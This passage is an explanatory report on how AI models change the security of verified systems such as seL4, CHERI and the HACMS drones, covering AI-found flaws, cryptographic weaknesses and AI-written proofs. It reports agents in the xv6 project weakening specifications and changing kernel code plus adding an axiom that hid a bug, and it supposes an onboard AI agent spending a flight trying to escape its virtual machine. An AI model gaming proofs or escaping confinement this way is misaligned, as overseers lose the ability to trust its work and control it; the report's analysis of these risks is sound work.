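If the mistake was so obscure that the team had only a 10% chance of finding it, their failure would lower the figure only to 47%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why better attackers matter. In 2017 few adversaries could have found a very obscure mistake. An adversary with AI models can run many searches at once for months, so the mistakes the red team was most likely to miss are now much more dangerous.

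The proofs don't have this weakness, because seL4's integrity theorem covers every sequence of system calls a program could make, however the attacker found it. This is some reason to keep trusting the tests in which the red team could not escape from a virtual machine. But the versions of seL4 on the HACMS aircraft did not have the full set of proofs, so confidence in those aircraft depends more on the tests, which are now out of date. DARPA could repeat them with AI models as the attackers, and the quadcopter's published code would make that fairly cheap.

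An AI agent on board could also be the attacker. It would already be inside a virtual machine, like the red team, and could spend the whole flight trying to escape.

### A FreeBSD flaw tried on CHERI

In spring 2026 an AI model found a flaw in the kernel of FreeBSD, a widely used operating system. An attacker could use the flaw to take complete control of a computer over a network. CheriBSD, the CHERI version of FreeBSD, contains the same code, so a researcher at Cambridge tried the first step of the attack on it.

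Davis (2026), in *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD*, reports that the processor detected an access outside a buffer's bounds and trapped before the attack could corrupt any memory. The kernel stopped and the computer had to restart. Because the attack could now only crash the computer, not take it over, the flaw's severity rating fell from Critical to High.

The test involved one flaw, of exactly the kind that CHERI's designers set out to stop. Davis works for Capabilities Limited, which supports CHERI research. The test is good evidence that CHERI works just as well when an AI model finds the flaw, but it doesn't measure what share of AI-discovered flaws CHERI would stop.

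On an aircraft, the effect of a software crash depends on which component fails. The HACMS quadcopter kept flying without its camera software, but if the flight computer crashes, the aircraft may be lost. An attacker who can crash the camera software once can crash it again after each restart, and so disable the camera for the whole mission. Davis suggests that compartments might let the affected service fail without stopping the kernel, but the CHERI researchers are still working on this.

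### What is left to attack

The most obvious targets for an attacker who can't get past the verified part of seL4 or CHERI's bounds checks are components without proofs, such as device drivers, boot code, and VxWorks on the Little Bird's flight computer. The serious flaws that seL4's developers fixed in 2026 were all in code or hardware operations that the proofs did not cover. AI models make it easier for both attackers and developers to search for such flaws.

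Attackers can also target a system's configuration. A designer may have given a component one channel too many, and a human reviewer could easily overlook it in a list of thousands of kernel objects. The defender has an advantage here, because an AI model can search the same list before the aircraft takes off. Problems that arise only when correct components interact are harder to find. In a keynote listed by the seL4 Foundation, Anjana Rajan, a former White House official, warned that every component may behave exactly as proved while the whole system remains unpredictable.

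Hardware may be the hardest of these weaknesses to fix. An AI model that found a new timing channel, or a way to change a memory controller's settings, could defeat isolation without contradicting any theorem. Engineers can't repair a chip in the field as they would a driver, although new firmware sometimes helps.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

The HACMS designers also assumed that the aircraft's encryption was strong. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptography on which internet security depends. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so fixing the code would not remove them. The companies consider them no immediate threat to the public and have not published their methods.

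They did not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether any particular drone's radio link is at risk. Three days earlier, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the US National Security Agency had called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but three federal bodies, including the same agency, had said in a statement that they found no immediate and widespread threat.

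If an adversary could forge a ground station's authentication, the encryption component on a HACMS aircraft would accept the adversary's commands. seL4 would then deliver them to the right component, as its specification requires, and CHERI would not stop them because the software would be making only legitimate memory accesses.

The remedy is to change the cryptography. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards agency. These standards rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. A military would have to update all the aircraft and ground stations that communicate with each other, which could take much longer. On a system like the HACMS quadcopter, where one component holds the keys, engineers could at least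 replace that component without rewriting the others.

New cryptography can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no systems in use. Designers should therefore plan to replace the cryptography more than once during an aircraft's life.

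### How much cheaper proofs have become

The best evidence that AI reduces the work of proving software correct comes from xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe verifying the xv6 kernel with Claude agents in 102 days, or about seven person-months for the two of them. seL4's original proof is usually said to have taken about 20 person-years, roughly 36 times as much, although Heiser later estimated only 12 person-years.

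| | seL4's original proof | The xv6 proof |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Human effort | About 20 person-years | Two people for 102 days |
| Lines of proof | About 200,000 | About 1.27 million, including the framework and some user programs |
| Several processor cores | No | Yes |
| Startup code and assembly | Assumed correct | Included |
| Compiler | Assumed correct | No need to trust it |
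| Confidentiality | Added in 2013 | No |

The xv6 theorem describes what the whole machine can display. For example, if a user types a command to print "hello world", the machine can print only those words or one of a few listed errors. This holds whichever cores run the programs, even if the power fails. The theorem also guarantees that no user program can corrupt the kernel. While working on the proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found ten bugs in the kernel.

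Other teams are unlikely to save as much. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts and designed the main ideas of the proof themselves. The agents were good at completing proofs but bad at choosing useful abstractions, and several times spent days adding material without getting closer to the goal. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a similar experience with an earlier version of these tools, which could complete many difficult steps but needed an expert to manage the project.

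Two groups have tested AI models on seL4's theorems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined a small language model with Isabelle's existing tools and proved up to 77.6% of a set of seL4 theorems. Working with the system reduced experts' proof writing by 71% on average. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proved 52% of 660 seL4 theorems with a model small enough to run on an organisation's own computers. A defence contractor may need a local model because it often can't send its code to an outside company.

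In both tests, people had already written the theorems and most of the supporting results, so the percentages overstate how much of a new verification project these models could do alone. Larger models do better on individual proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan and Kan, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 proved every theorem it was given, including all 318 in a library where earlier AI systems had proved barely one in eight.

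AI may help even more with maintaining proofs. Any change to xv6's source code changes the compiled program and breaks parts of the proof, but an agent repaired it within several hours each time. Similar repairs could shorten the wait between a new version of seL4 and its proofs. In DARPA's PROVERS programme, the Collins team and its partners are building a framework for agents that write and verify components for seL4. People still approve the designs and the properties to prove.

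### Why the author of a proof need not be trusted

Engineers can rely on proofs from the same kind of AI model that seL4 is supposed to confine because, although proofs are hard to find, checking them is mechanical. A proof assistant such as Isabelle has a small core that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier results by one of a fixed set of logical rules. The rest of the program, and anyone who uses it, has to go through this core to prove a theorem.

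A CHERI program can make a valid capability only from another valid capability. Similarly, only Isabelle's core can make a theorem, and it does so from axioms and theorems it already has. If an AI model writes an invalid proof, the core rejects it, whether the model made a mistake or meant to deceive.

So no one has to read the 1.27 million lines about xv6. Rocq, the proof assistant that Kaashoek and Zeldovich used, checks them in about an hour. An agent later translated the whole proof for Lean, another proof assistant, which also accepted it. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) took the same approach further. In five weeks, AI agents directed by one researcher produced verified software and a processor design to run it, and no human reviewed any of the proofs.

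### What people still have to read

The core checks that a theorem is true, but not that it is the theorem somebody needed. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, warns that machine-checked proofs are highly sensitive to how the theorem is stated, and that experts often have to check the statement.

In the xv6 project, for example, agents proved a theorem that was supposed to show that files survive a power failure. But the proof assumed that the machine always restarted with a brand-new disk, so the theorem was true but useless. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but neither researcher had read it to the end, and they learned of the problem only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

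On another occasion, an agent could not complete a proof because the kernel had a bug. The agent didn't recognise the bug, and it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. These changes hid the problem. Rocq can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so the researchers could check for added axioms automatically. Agents had also been weakening specifications to make the proofs easier, so the researchers moved the specifications into separate files. Neither measure would reveal an unrealistic assumption in a theorem, such as the new disk.

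The description of the hardware can be wrong as well. The official model of RISC-V processors had an error that let one core restore another core's deleted memory mapping, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich found it only because they could not complete their proof. To know what the final xv6 theorem means, a reader has to understand about 4,600 lines of definitions and 21,000 lines of the processor model. These are far shorter than the proof, but studying them carefully still takes several weeks.

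On the drone from the earlier example, the most important specification would be the one for the checker that examines the agent's waypoints. Suppose it required only that every accepted waypoint be inside the permitted area. A checker that rejected everything would meet this requirement, as would one that let the agent fly the aircraft into a hillside within the area. An AI model could prove either checker correct. Someone who understands the mission as well as the logic has to notice that the specification omits altitude and doesn't require the checker to accept good waypoints.
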